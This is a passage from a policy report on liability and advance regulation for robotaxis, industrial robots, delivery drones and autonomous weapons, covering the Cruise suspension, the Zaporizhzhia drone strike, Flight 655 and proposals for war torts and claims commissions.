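California's permit system had its most visible effect after the Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian on 2 October 2023. On 24 October the state immediately suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the California DMV said that the cars were not safe for public operation, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that its conduct posed an unreasonable risk. Cruise could still test with a safety driver and could apply to have the suspended permits restored.

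The department acted within 22 days, whereas the victims in *Benavides* waited more than six years for a verdict. It didn't have to settle what the pedestrian's injuries were worth or how much of the blame belonged to the human driver who had hit her first, but it needed accurate information. Federal prosecutors describe a similar problem at NHTSA in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Cruise employees tried to show the agency a video the morning after the crash, but the part showing the dragging did not play. The written report that afternoon omitted the dragging, and Cruise did not correct it even though it gave NHTSA the full video the same day.

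Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how their software behaved after a collision. Its leaders left, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* reports that the unit had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, and GM blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding. The suspension probably hastened the end of a business that was already in trouble.

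The settlement with the pedestrian was tiny compared with those losses and would hardly have taken the cars off the road by itself. Meanwhile, Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand. California could remove one operator without giving up the technology, which a general ban would not have allowed.

### Would Congress take that power away?

Congress has not passed a law on driverless cars. Representative Bob Latta introduced the latest attempt, the SELF DRIVE Act, in February 2026, after versions in 2017 and 2021 failed. It would order federal safety standards for automated vehicles by September 2027 and override state restrictions. Adam Raviv, a lawyer quoted in FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026), thinks it would cut the patchwork of state rules "to tatters". California might then be unable to require the kind of permit that it took from Cruise.

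The bill would make companies write a safety case, but the government would not have to verify it. Land Line's *Don't take the driverless trucking company's word for it, OOIDA says* (2026) reports that an association of small truckers objected to "unverified assertions" by firms with money at stake. The objection is sound, even though the association's members stand to lose work to driverless trucks. A safety case that no official checks does little to stop a careless company, although a victim's lawyer might later find it useful.

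A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. In May another committee approved a $580 billion highway bill whose section on driverless trucks would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a performance standard. Makers would then use a safety case to certify their own compliance. The full House never voted on the highway bill, and the current highway law expires on 11 December. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms* (2026) predicts another temporary extension, which would leave the matter to the Congress that meets on 3 January. Rick Larsen, the Democrat who released the highway bill with the outgoing Republican chairman, is likely to lead the House transportation committee, so the truck section may well return.

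### Factory robots and delivery drones

Robots in European factories and warehouses will come under the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive and keeps its basic approach, in which the maker assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the machine. National inspectors can ask for the file later, but usually nobody outside the company looks at it before sale.

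Software that performs a safety function and has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning is subject to a stricter procedure, in which an independent body must assess it before sale. One example is a vision system that keeps learning after installation and stops a warehouse robot when someone steps in front of it. It is debatable whether the wording also covers a neural network that did all its learning before the robot left the factory.

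Under the Regulation, a business that substantially modifies a robot after sale in a way that creates new dangers takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it affected. Calo wanted to protect the original makers of open robots from lawsuits over such changes. European law requires the modifier to check the result, which might prevent some of the accidents that lead to those lawsuits.

Legislation of this kind sets goals, such as keeping people clear of dangerous moving parts, and leaves the engineering to technical standards. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. The first part applies to the robot's maker and the second to whoever installs it in a workplace. The maker can't assess every danger alone, because an arm that is fairly harmless moving cardboard may be lethal once the customer fits a blade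 to it. Where people work beside the robot, the standard limits how hard it may press against them, with lower limits for the face than for the thigh.

Compliance with ISO standards is voluntary. But when the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to follow it. The American workplace safety agency has no specific standard for industrial robots and relies on general rules about guarding machines and on employers' duty to remove recognised hazards.

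Delivery drones face stricter control, because aviation authorities were already deciding who could fly before drones arrived. In the United States, a company that carries goods for payment beyond the pilot's sight has needed an air carrier certificate, much as a small airline does. Wing, a sister company of Google, got the first for drone delivery in 2019. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a more standardised system of permits and certificates for flights beyond the pilot's sight. In the EU, an operator normally needs authorisation from a national authority for such flights. The operator must first assess what the drone could hit on the ground and in the air.

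### Does obeying the rules protect a maker in court?

An injured person may sue a maker that met every advance rule. Under an express provision of American vehicle law, complying with a federal safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the law judges have developed through cases. In most states a jury may count compliance in the maker's favour but can still find the product defective. Kolstad and colleagues' case for low minimum standards depends on makers still facing liability after they comply.

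Florida's courts go further and presume that a product is not defective if it met government safety rules relevant to the accident, although the victim can rebut this. The rules must be designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, so compliance with a standard on windscreen wipers would not help a company whose driving software failed to detect a pedestrian. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, compliance is a defence only if a mandatory legal requirement itself caused the defect. Following a voluntary standard such as ISO 10218 is no defence, though it may help to show that the robot was as safe as people could expect.

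In a lawsuit, breaking a safety rule usually hurts the maker more than obeying it helps. In many American states, a breach counts as negligence in itself if the rule was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm, though the victim must still prove that the breach caused the injury. Under the new Directive, courts similarly presume that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered.

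A missing permit is a weaker basis for a claim. If a company runs a robotaxi without permission and the car hits somebody while driving perfectly well, the company has broken the law, but the lack of a permit did not make the car drive any worse. New York's highest court reasoned this way in 1926, when it held that a patient suing an unlicensed chiropractor still had to prove careless treatment.

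A federal rule can occasionally block a state lawsuit, which lawyers call pre-emption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag. The federal government had let makers choose among several safety systems so that airbags would spread gradually, and a state duty to install them would have defeated that plan. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a claim that one rear seat should have had a lap-and-shoulder belt instead of a lap belt. Federal rules gave makers a choice there too, but preserving that choice was not an important aim of the regulation.

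These cases suggest that driverless-car makers have little protection from state lawsuits today, because no federal standard on how the software should drive exists to conflict with them. A future standard could protect makers if it deliberately left them a choice. The driverless-truck section of the highway bill is meant to avoid this question. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the section neither expands nor limits strict liability and leaves existing defences unchanged.

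A thorough check in advance can replace liability for medical devices, including surgical robots. In 2008 the US Supreme Court blocked most claims under state law over devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process. In 1996 it had allowed claims over devices cleared by a quicker route, which mainly asks whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The da Vinci surgical robot took the quicker route, so its patients can sue the maker. If it had gone through full approval, the regulator would have checked it more thoroughly, but patients would have had fewer rights to sue over problems the regulator missed.

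Britain combines advance rules and liability differently. An authorised self-driving car's insurer will pay injured people under the 2018 law, while the person in the driving seat will be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the government can also order regulated companies to compensate people for losses, and even "annoyance", caused by a breach of the rules. A victim could therefore be compensated after a regulator's investigation without having to prove the breach in court.

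### Why the EU's AI Act leaves out weapons

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most developed set of advance rules for AI. It bans some uses and requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. But Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private firm.

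The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so the Act still covers recognition software that a company sells for both warehouse robots and attack drones. The Act also applies if somebody later uses a military system for policing or another civilian purpose. The Machinery Regulation also excludes weapons, and the EU's drone rules do not cover military flights. A European company therefore needs permission to deliver a parcel by drone beyond the pilot's sight, but none of these rules would require it to show that a drone built only for armies can tell soldiers from civilians.

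The lawmakers excluded military systems for legal reasons, not because they thought them safe. They explained in the Act's preamble that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and that public international law is the more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. This is hard to reconcile with Petit and De Cooman's hope that the EU might make a better start on regulating such weapons than the United Nations.

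European armies still have to obey international humanitarian law and their own national rules, but the Act's duties do not apply when the user is a soldier. For example, the Act requires an employer's software for ranking job applicants to let a person overrule it, but sets no such requirement for target-selection software sold only to armies.

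## Who can be held liable when an autonomous weapon kills civilians?

European Union rules require a firm to assess the dangers of a robot gardener before selling it there, but they do not cover a drone built purely for war. If such a drone kills civilians, their relatives have to rely on the law that applies after an attack.

| Route | Who would answer | What it requires | Where it tends to stop |
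|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes trial | The soldier who launched the weapon | Intent, or at least recklessness | Nobody meant the harm, or the suspect is out of reach |
| Command responsibility | The commander | A subordinate's crime | A machine cannot commit a crime |
| State responsibility | The attacking state | A breach of international law | No court has jurisdiction |
| Lawsuit against a state | The attacking state | A court that will hear the case | Sovereign immunity |
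| Lawsuit against the maker | A company | A defect or carelessness | Military contractor defences, or too weak a link to the attack |

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that killed Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 apparently missed its target. It was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station but failed to get round a nearby building and exploded, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises the *New York Times* investigation. Meduza notes that Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the city since May.

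The day after the investigation appeared, experts still said there was no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*. Both accounts can be true, because this drone was apparently looking for propane tanks when it killed three people.

### War crimes and intent

Armies may attack only military objectives. A petrol station that serves ordinary motorists is a civilian object, but one that regularly fuels army vehicles can be a lawful target. A court would have to decide which kind this station was and what the attackers believed about it.

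A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. The law professor Rebecca Crootof explains in *War Torts* (2016) that the accused must generally have acted wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means accepting that a result may happen without being sure it will. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires "intent and knowledge", and the court's judges have read this as excluding recklessness.

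According to the Ukrainian reconstruction, a person sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, and the drone was to choose which tank to hit. Intent may therefore be less of a problem than the word "autonomous" suggests. If the person who sent the drone knew the station was civilian, they directed an attack at a civilian object, which is a war crime under the Rome Statute even if the weapon misses.

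Crootof is more interested in a harder case, in which nobody acts intentionally or recklessly. Suppose a soldier sends a well-tested drone to find army fuel trucks at a depot, and it mistakes the propane tanks of a nearby petrol station for a truck. Crootof believes that nobody can or should be criminally liable for such an attack. If the soldier had known that the drone often confused the two, launching it near a petrol station would have been reckless. That might satisfy a court applying the broader standard, but perhaps not the ICC.

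Proving what an attacker knew is hard even when people aim the weapon. Euromaidan Press' *Repeated Russian missile-targeting failures may themselves violate the laws of war* (2026) reports that Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights group, investigated four Russian strikes. The group found a war crime in only one, a cruise missile attack that killed 13 people at a pizzeria in Kramatorsk in 2023. Soldiers had been present at all four sites, which made the attackers' purpose harder to establish.

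When a pilot steers a drone by video, the footage can help show what the pilot knew and which target they selected, according to Tribunal for Putin's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack*. An autonomous drone that transmits nothing gives its operator no such footage. The code and terrain images that investigators recovered in Zaporizhzhia may show what the drone was searching for, but probably not who chose the petrol station or what that person believed about it.

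Even when the case is strong, it can be hard to bring the suspects to court. In June, Ukrainian prosecutors named ten Russian servicemen as suspects over drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region. Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on killer robots would not stop human safaris* (2026) argues that the process can go no further than naming them, and that there is no realistic prospect of a defendant at the ICC. The first claim is too strong, because some national courts can try people in their absence. In 2022 a Dutch court did this, convicting three men over the missile that brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and sentencing them to life in prison. But none of them has served any of that sentence, because Russia does not hand over such suspects.

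A conviction would also bring the victims little money. In *The Case for War Torts*, Crootof (2022) counted three cases in which the ICC had ordered reparations. Only one order, against Ahmad al-Mahdi for the destruction of shrines in Timbuktu, required individual payments to compensate victims. Al-Mahdi had no money, so a fund that depends largely on donations had to provide it.

### The commander

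Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for war crimes they did not order if they had effective control over the subordinates who committed them, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Crootof describes the usual standard as close to gross negligence, which is easier to prove than intent.

The doctrine nevertheless requires a crime by someone else. If the soldier who programmed the Zaporizhzhia drone committed a war crime, a commander who let it happen could be guilty too. In the fuel-truck case the soldier committed no crime, and the drone cannot commit one, so the commander had no crime to prevent or punish. Crootof adds that it is unclear what effective control over an autonomous weapon would mean, since a commander cannot discipline a machine and may not be able to foresee what it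 will do.

This protection should weaken as commanders learn how a weapon fails. Commanders who launch the same model after learning that it crashes into buildings and kills bystanders can no longer claim that the danger was unforeseeable. A prosecutor might then charge them directly for launching it recklessly, without relying on a subordinate's crime.

### The attacking state

Under international law, Russia is responsible for what its armed forces do. Crootof argues that a state is responsible for the actions of any autonomous weapon it fields, whether lawyers compare the weapon to a missile or to a soldier. A state that breaches international law must make full reparation, and many breaches do not require intent. Euromaidan Press quotes Volodymyr Hryshko's view that repeatedly failing to take feasible precautions may itself be a violation, whether or not anyone meant to harm civilians.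 Ukraine could make the same argument if Russia kept sending drones into a city knowing that they could not steer around buildings.

The law allows for honest mistakes, though, and it accepts incidental civilian deaths that are not excessive compared with the military advantage. Crootof cites the US military's law of war manual, under which poor judgment that leads to civilian deaths is not by itself a breach of the duty to take precautions. The fuel-truck attack might therefore involve no breach. Ukraine also has an argument that most victims of war lack. The invasion was itself unlawful, so Russia may owe reparation for the damage it caused, including damage from strikes that would otherwise have been lawful.

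The main difficulty is finding a court that can hear the case. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. By Crootof's count in 2016, 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its jurisdiction in general, but Russia, China, France and the United States did not. Russians and Ukrainians could once complain about Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, but that court cannot hear complaints about Russian acts after 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

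Even a successful claim might not help the families directly, because reparation normally goes from one state to another. Crootof notes that the victims' government may spend it on rebuilding schools and hospitals, or may give up its citizens' claims in a peace treaty.

### Suing a state

The families could try to sue Russia themselves. The main obstacle is sovereign immunity, which generally protects a state from lawsuits in another country's courts. Italian courts allowed victims of Nazi forced labour and massacres to sue Germany, but in 2012 the ICJ ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity, even though the Nazis' acts were grave violations of the law of war.

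Ukraine's Supreme Court decided in 2022 that Russia could no longer claim immunity in Ukrainian courts for harm caused by its aggression. A family in Zaporizhzhia can therefore win a judgment at home, but to collect it they must persuade a foreign court to seize Russian property, which usually has its own immunity. Ukraine's justice minister, Denys Maslov, has called for an international discussion about limiting the immunity of aggressor states, according to Sud.ua's *Denys Maslov*.

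Immunity from foreign courts does not stop victims from suing a state in its own courts. Few people would expect a Moscow court to hear this case fairly, but victims of democratic states have also struggled. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan called in an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen, killing many civilians. Germany's highest civil court held in 2016 that the German law on compensation for official misconduct did not cover military operations abroad. In 2022, however, a Dutch court found the Netherlands liable for bombing a house in Afghanistan in 2007, because the state could not show that it had good reason to treat the house as a military target.

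### Iran Air Flight 655

The best precedent for a lethal mistake involving an automated weapon system dates from 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, when the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, 66 of them children. The ship had pursued Iranian gunboats into Iranian waters. It carried Aegis, a new combat system that tracked aircraft and could guide missiles to them. The crew mistook the airliner, which was on a scheduled flight to Dubai, for an F-14 fighter.

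Crootof writes that Aegis had mislabelled the aircraft. The US Navy's investigation attributed the error to the crew, who believed the plane was descending towards them when Aegis correctly showed it climbing. Either way, Aegis was not operating autonomously, because people decided to fire. Nobody was publicly punished. A prosecutor would have struggled to prove a war crime, since the crew believed they were under attack.

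Relatives of some of the passengers sued both the US government and the companies that built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the whole case. American law lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but it excludes claims arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war. The judges held that this exception applied even though Congress had never declared war.

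Their reasoning reverses Shavell's argument for liability. They accepted that the prospect of damages makes people more careful, but concluded that Congress did not want soldiers to be cautious in combat when boldness might be necessary. They also thought it made little sense to compensate the victims of a negligent attack when people the military had harmed deliberately would get nothing.

Iran brought its own claim against the United States at the ICJ in 1989, and the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. The two countries settled in 1996, before the court had ruled on that question. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. It expressed deep regret but never admitted legal liability.

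The families received money only because their government pressed the claim for them, and it took almost eight years. Iran also had unusual leverage, because aviation treaties and a friendship treaty with the United States gave it an arguable route to the ICJ. A family whose relative dies on the ground seldom has such a treaty to rely on.

### Suing the maker

An American arms maker has a defence that a car company lacks. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter sued its maker. The escape hatch opened outwards, so the pilot could not push it open against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable under state law for the design of military equipment in the following conditions:

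- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The defence stops juries from overruling the government's choice of design. This reasoning works well for a hatch, which an officer can examine in a drawing. It applies less clearly to a neural network, because approving the software does not specify which objects it will mistake for a tank. A contract that demanded only 95% accuracy might not count as a reasonably precise specification of the design, and a less accurate weapon would not meet that requirement. The maker could therefore lose the defence, but the claimant would still have to prove a defect, probably without access to secret test data.

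*Koohi* gave contractors a second defence. The families argued that Aegis was defectively designed, but the court held that its makers owed no duty of care to people the military attacked in combat. Other courts later extended this protection to contractors who provided services to the military, until *Hencely v. Fluor* reached the Supreme Court.

In November 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan detonated a suicide vest, killing several people and severely injuring Winston Hencely, an American soldier who had confronted him. An Army investigation found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man properly. Hencely sued, and Fluor argued that state negligence law did not apply on the base because war is a matter for the federal government alone. The lower courts agreed, but in April 2026 the Supreme Court sided with Hencely, holding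 that federal law does not displace such claims when the military neither ordered nor authorised the conduct.

The ruling matters for autonomous weapons because contractors may keep updating the software after delivery. If a company installed an untested update against the Army's instructions and the weapon killed someone, the company could no longer escape a lawsuit just because the death happened in a war zone. A company that did what the Army wanted would still have the *Boyle* defence. The case over Flight 655 would probably still have failed under *Hencely*, since the Navy itself decided to fire.

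None of this applies to the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose Russian manufacturer is beyond the reach of any sympathetic court. A claim against a foreign parts supplier looks more practical. Nvidia confirmed to *The New York Times* that the photographed computers were its Jetson Orin, a civilian module for robots. The Insider reports that the company denies selling the modules in Russia and says it cannot trace every resold device. The module seems to have worked properly, so a product defect claim would fail. The families would have to prove that Nvidia carelessly ignored signs that its products were reaching Russian weapons makers, and that better controls would have kept this module out of the drone.

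Other Ukrainians are already making this argument in court. In December 2025, victims of Russian attacks sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser in Texas, accusing them of ignoring the flow of chips to Russia. Such a case has to overcome the objections that an army chose to fire the weapon and that cheap general-purpose chips pass through many intermediaries.

### Is there an accountability gap?

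An accountability gap exists when serious harm occurs and no person or body is legally responsible. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known moral argument that autonomous weapons create such a gap. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It could be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army about the system's limits, or if the system had learned things they never taught it. It could also be unfair to blame the commander, who sent the aircraft out but could not control its choice of target. Punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow thought that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

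In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic examined criminal and civil liability in detail, including the American legal defences for the military and its contractors. They found serious obstacles to both kinds of liability. They also doubted that a fund paying victims regardless of fault would do much to deter or condemn unlawful killing. They recommended banning fully autonomous weapons, one of several treaty proposals that respond to this accountability gap.

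One reply is that a human always decides to deploy the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), also says that the people using a weapon must comply with the law, whatever its level of autonomy. This reply works well for the Zaporizhzhia case, where somebody sent explosives to a petrol station. It is less convincing for the fuel-truck case, because the soldier who launched a well-tested drone at a depot did nothing criminal. In 2021 Marta Bo, a scholar of international criminal law, examined the cases in between, where an operator knowingly runs a risk that the machine will attack civilians. The ICC's intent requirement is a serious obstacle in those cases, so a person may be morally responsible and still not be convicted.

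Responsibility can be even harder to assign when many people are involved. The Zaporizhzhia drone was one of about six flying together. In coordinated swarms, responsibility "diffuses across the whole package", according to Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?*, and investigators cannot tell from any single drone's behaviour whether the operation was lawful. But if one lead drone coordinates the others, the decision is concentrated there, and investigators can focus on that drone and the people who programmed it.

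Another reply is that killings by human soldiers can leave gaps in liability too. In August 2021 the human crew of an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. If that outcome is acceptable, it is hard to object to autonomous weapons merely because nobody goes to prison after an honest error. But one could equally conclude that existing law is too lenient, and that autonomous weapons would extend this lenience to more deaths.

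Some defenders go further and say that machines may kill fewer civilians. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argued in 2023 that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who does not get tired, frightened or angry. Flight 655 partly supports his argument, because the machine's data were right and the frightened crew misread them. The critics answer that machines that do well in tests may do worse when there is smoke or jamming, or when an enemy is trying to fool the sensors. A software fault can also affect every copy of a drone, whereas one soldier's panic affects one attack. The dispute is hard to settle because armies publish little data on how often people and machines hit the wrong target under the same conditions.

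Better accuracy answers only part of Sparrow's argument. If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, that would be a strong reason to use them, but the families of those they did kill might still have nobody to hold responsible.

### Crootof's war torts

Crootof accepts that the gap is real but rejects a ban, because she thinks the weapons are useful and may prove more humane than soldiers. She also opposes stretching criminal law to cover accidents, since punishment without guilt is unjust. In 2016 she proposed a solution based on tort law, which makes people pay for harm without calling them criminals. States would be strictly liable when their autonomous weapons seriously violated IHL. They would owe compensation even if everyone had been careful, unless they could prove that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

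Strict liability has the same advantages here as for a robot maker. Victims do not have to find out which programmer or officer was careless, which Crootof considers nearly impossible with a complex autonomous system. It also gives the army a reason to use the weapons less often, keep them away from civilians and make each attack safer. Crootof expects it to improve protection against hacking too, since a state would pay for its weapon's actions even if an enemy had tampered with it. But an enemy might then trick a weapon into attacking civilians to embarrass and bankrupt the state that owns it.

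The 2016 proposal still excluded many victims because it required a serious violation of IHL. If the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had been fuelling tanks, and three deaths were not excessive compared with the military value of destroying it, Russia would have owed nothing under the proposal, even though the victims were just as innocent.

*War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) removed that limit. It proposed that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict, whatever weapon they used. This addresses the objection that human soldiers also leave liability gaps, because the families in Kabul would have the same claim as those in Zaporizhzhia. The broader scope also makes the proposal far more expensive, so governments are less likely to accept it.

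*War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* follows a similar principle but relies less on international institutions. Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026) propose that a state compensate any civilian harmed by its military operations. They model this on an American programme from the Second World War era that requires compensation for civilian contractors injured or killed by the hazards of war. A single country could adopt such a scheme without a treaty, but the countries most careless with civilian lives would have the least interest in doing so.

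### Who would pay?

Crootof wants the state to pay because it has the most money and decides which weapons to buy. Several states already make voluntary (*ex gratia*) payments to some victims. The United States paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007, according to a press report she cites. Such payments imply no legal duty, so a family that gets nothing cannot appeal to a court. In Iraq the American military's usual limit was $2,500 for a death, about one hundredth of the average payment for the victims of Flight 655.

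The amount of compensation matters if the aim is to change how armies behave. Suppose a drone costs $5,000 and one launch in 100 kills a civilian. Better recognition software would add $1,000 to the price of each drone and halve that risk.

| Payment per death | Expected payment per launch | Saved by better software | Worth $1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $249,000, the average for Flight 655 | $2,490 | $1,245 | Yes |
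| $2,500, the usual limit in Iraq | $25 | $12.50 | No |

Liability may deter an army less than it deters a profit-seeking firm, though. A general who thinks a strike will win a battle may not care about a $2,490 payment that comes out of the treasury's budget. A small payment might even make civilian deaths seem like an ordinary business cost. Crootof also hopes that the information from claims would help armies learn from their mistakes, which they now have little reason to do. For example, 500 claims about one type of drone could reveal a fault that nobody had looked for.

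A state that refuses to pay resembles a judgment-proof company. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council made Iraq pay compensation out of its oil revenue, and a UN commission eventually distributed about $52 billion. Russia can veto any similar decision, so Ukraine's supporters are looking to other sources of money.

### Who would judge?

In 2016 Crootof suggested an independent tribunal for autonomous weapons, with officials who could bring cases for victims who could not afford to sue or whose government did not want to. By 2022 she was more open to other models. One was a claims commission, which works rather like an insurer and decides many cases quickly on limited evidence. Another was the fund for victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which let them choose between a payment and a lawsuit.

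The institutions for Ukraine show what a claims commission might look like. A Register of Damage began collecting claims in April 2024, and the last of its 43 categories opened on 30 September 2026. The categories include bodily injury and the death of relatives, according to UNN's *The International Register of Damage has opened all 43 categories of claims*. Ukrainians can apply through Diia, the government's mobile app. The register had received about 200,000 claims by mid-November, according to Anderson (2026), *In the digital realm of the "RD4U"*.

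A separate International Claims Commission is supposed to decide how much each claimant should get, and a future fund would pay. The European Union and 34 states signed the convention creating the commission on 16 December 2025. The convention covers damage from Russia's internationally wrongful acts, including aggression and violations of IHL, according to the American Society of International Law. Because aggression is included, the Zaporizhzhia families can probably claim without proving who programmed the drone or that the strike itself broke the law. Proving that a Russian attack killed their relatives should be enough, so whether the drone was autonomous hardly matters to their claims.

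The commission cannot begin work yet because its convention needs 25 ratifications and had only ten on 1 October (ZMINA, *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10*, 2026). Money is a bigger problem. Kyiv Independent's *Europe's compensation register for Russia's victims in Ukraine now fully operational* cites a World Bank estimate of $588 billion for Ukraine's reconstruction. Members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly have proposed using about €200 billion (roughly $230 billion) of frozen Russian assets, which would cover less than half of that estimate, and governments are considering the same assets for other support to Ukraine.

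The scheme is also narrow. A Russian civilian killed by a Ukrainian drone would have no claim under it, nor would victims of the wars in Sudan or Gaza. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, criticises such one-off institutions for helping only "specific and politically popular populations".

### Would states agree?

Crootof suggested in 2016 that states might prefer paying compensation to accepting blame. After shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the United States offered money to the victims' families within days but would not accept Iran's description of the attack as a crime. Crootof also predicted that the public would demand that somebody be punished after a terrible accident with an autonomous weapon. Without a system of tort liability, courts might stretch criminal law to meet that demand, so armies would have a reason to accept tort liability before such an accident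 happens.

The reaction to Zaporizhzhia does not fit this prediction very well. The heads of the UN and the ICRC responded to the growing use of autonomous weapons by calling for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Daily Sabah's *UN, Red Cross demand urgent rules to limit autonomous weapons*. They wanted rules in advance, and compensation played little part in the debate. But this was one strike that killed three people, by a country already accused of many war crimes, so it is weak evidence of what would happen after a massacre.

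Russia and the United States have opposed new binding rules on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing law is sufficient. A state that won't accept limits on how it uses a weapon may also be unwilling to accept unlimited liability for the harm the weapon causes. Ukraine might hesitate too, since its forces are, according to Meduza, testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Support for the Ukrainian commission is weak evidence that states would accept such liability themselves, because the states that signed its convention expect Russia to pay.

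States have occasionally accepted strict liability to one another, for instance for damage that falling space objects cause on the ground. Such damage is accidental, whereas armies fire weapons into places where they expect some civilians to die. A government that joined Crootof's wider scheme would be promising to pay for deaths that it foresees and that the law now lets it cause without compensation.

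## What rules are proposed for autonomous weapons before they are deployed?

Even if every state agreed to compensate civilians, the families in Zaporizhzhia would receive money only after the drone had exploded. Most diplomacy on autonomous weapons concerns rules that would apply earlier, when an army develops, buys or launches the weapon. A few such rules already exist, but armies check their own compliance.

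### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires any new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer can therefore approve a weapon with conditions. If tests showed that a drone built to attack army trucks hit a civilian vehicle in 1 out of 200 attacks over open desert, but in 1 out of 8 in a town, the reviewer could approve it for use only in the desert.

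More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not, though the United States has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. Most parties seem to neglect the duty to review weapons. Researchers know of standing review procedures in only about 20 states. Others may review weapons without announcing it, and many buy weapons abroad and may trust the seller to have reviewed them.

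A state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the reviews. Tesla also certified its own Cybercab, but NHTSA could then demand the evidence. No international body can require Russia to say whether it reviewed the Zaporizhzhia drone, or what any review found about the drone's ability to steer around buildings.

A single review is less useful for weapons that run on software, because an update can change what a drone recognises as a target, while a rifle stays the same. The CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) proposed further reviews in its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025). States would have had to review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon finds and attacks targets, but the group could not agree on this. In the United Nations' September transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*,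 France lists reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, and the United States says the group needed more time to settle when and how to do them.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) into how states are changing their procurement to adopt military AI faster. Reviews take place during procurement, so faster procurement may leave less time for them.

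The December draft listed reviews of new weapons among the things states "should" do in addition to their legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, objected that Article 36 already makes these reviews a legal obligation. By 4 September, "must" had replaced "should". Türkiye then stated that each state would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations, a United Nations transcript shows. This may require little of a state outside the Protocol.

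### The Pentagon's directive

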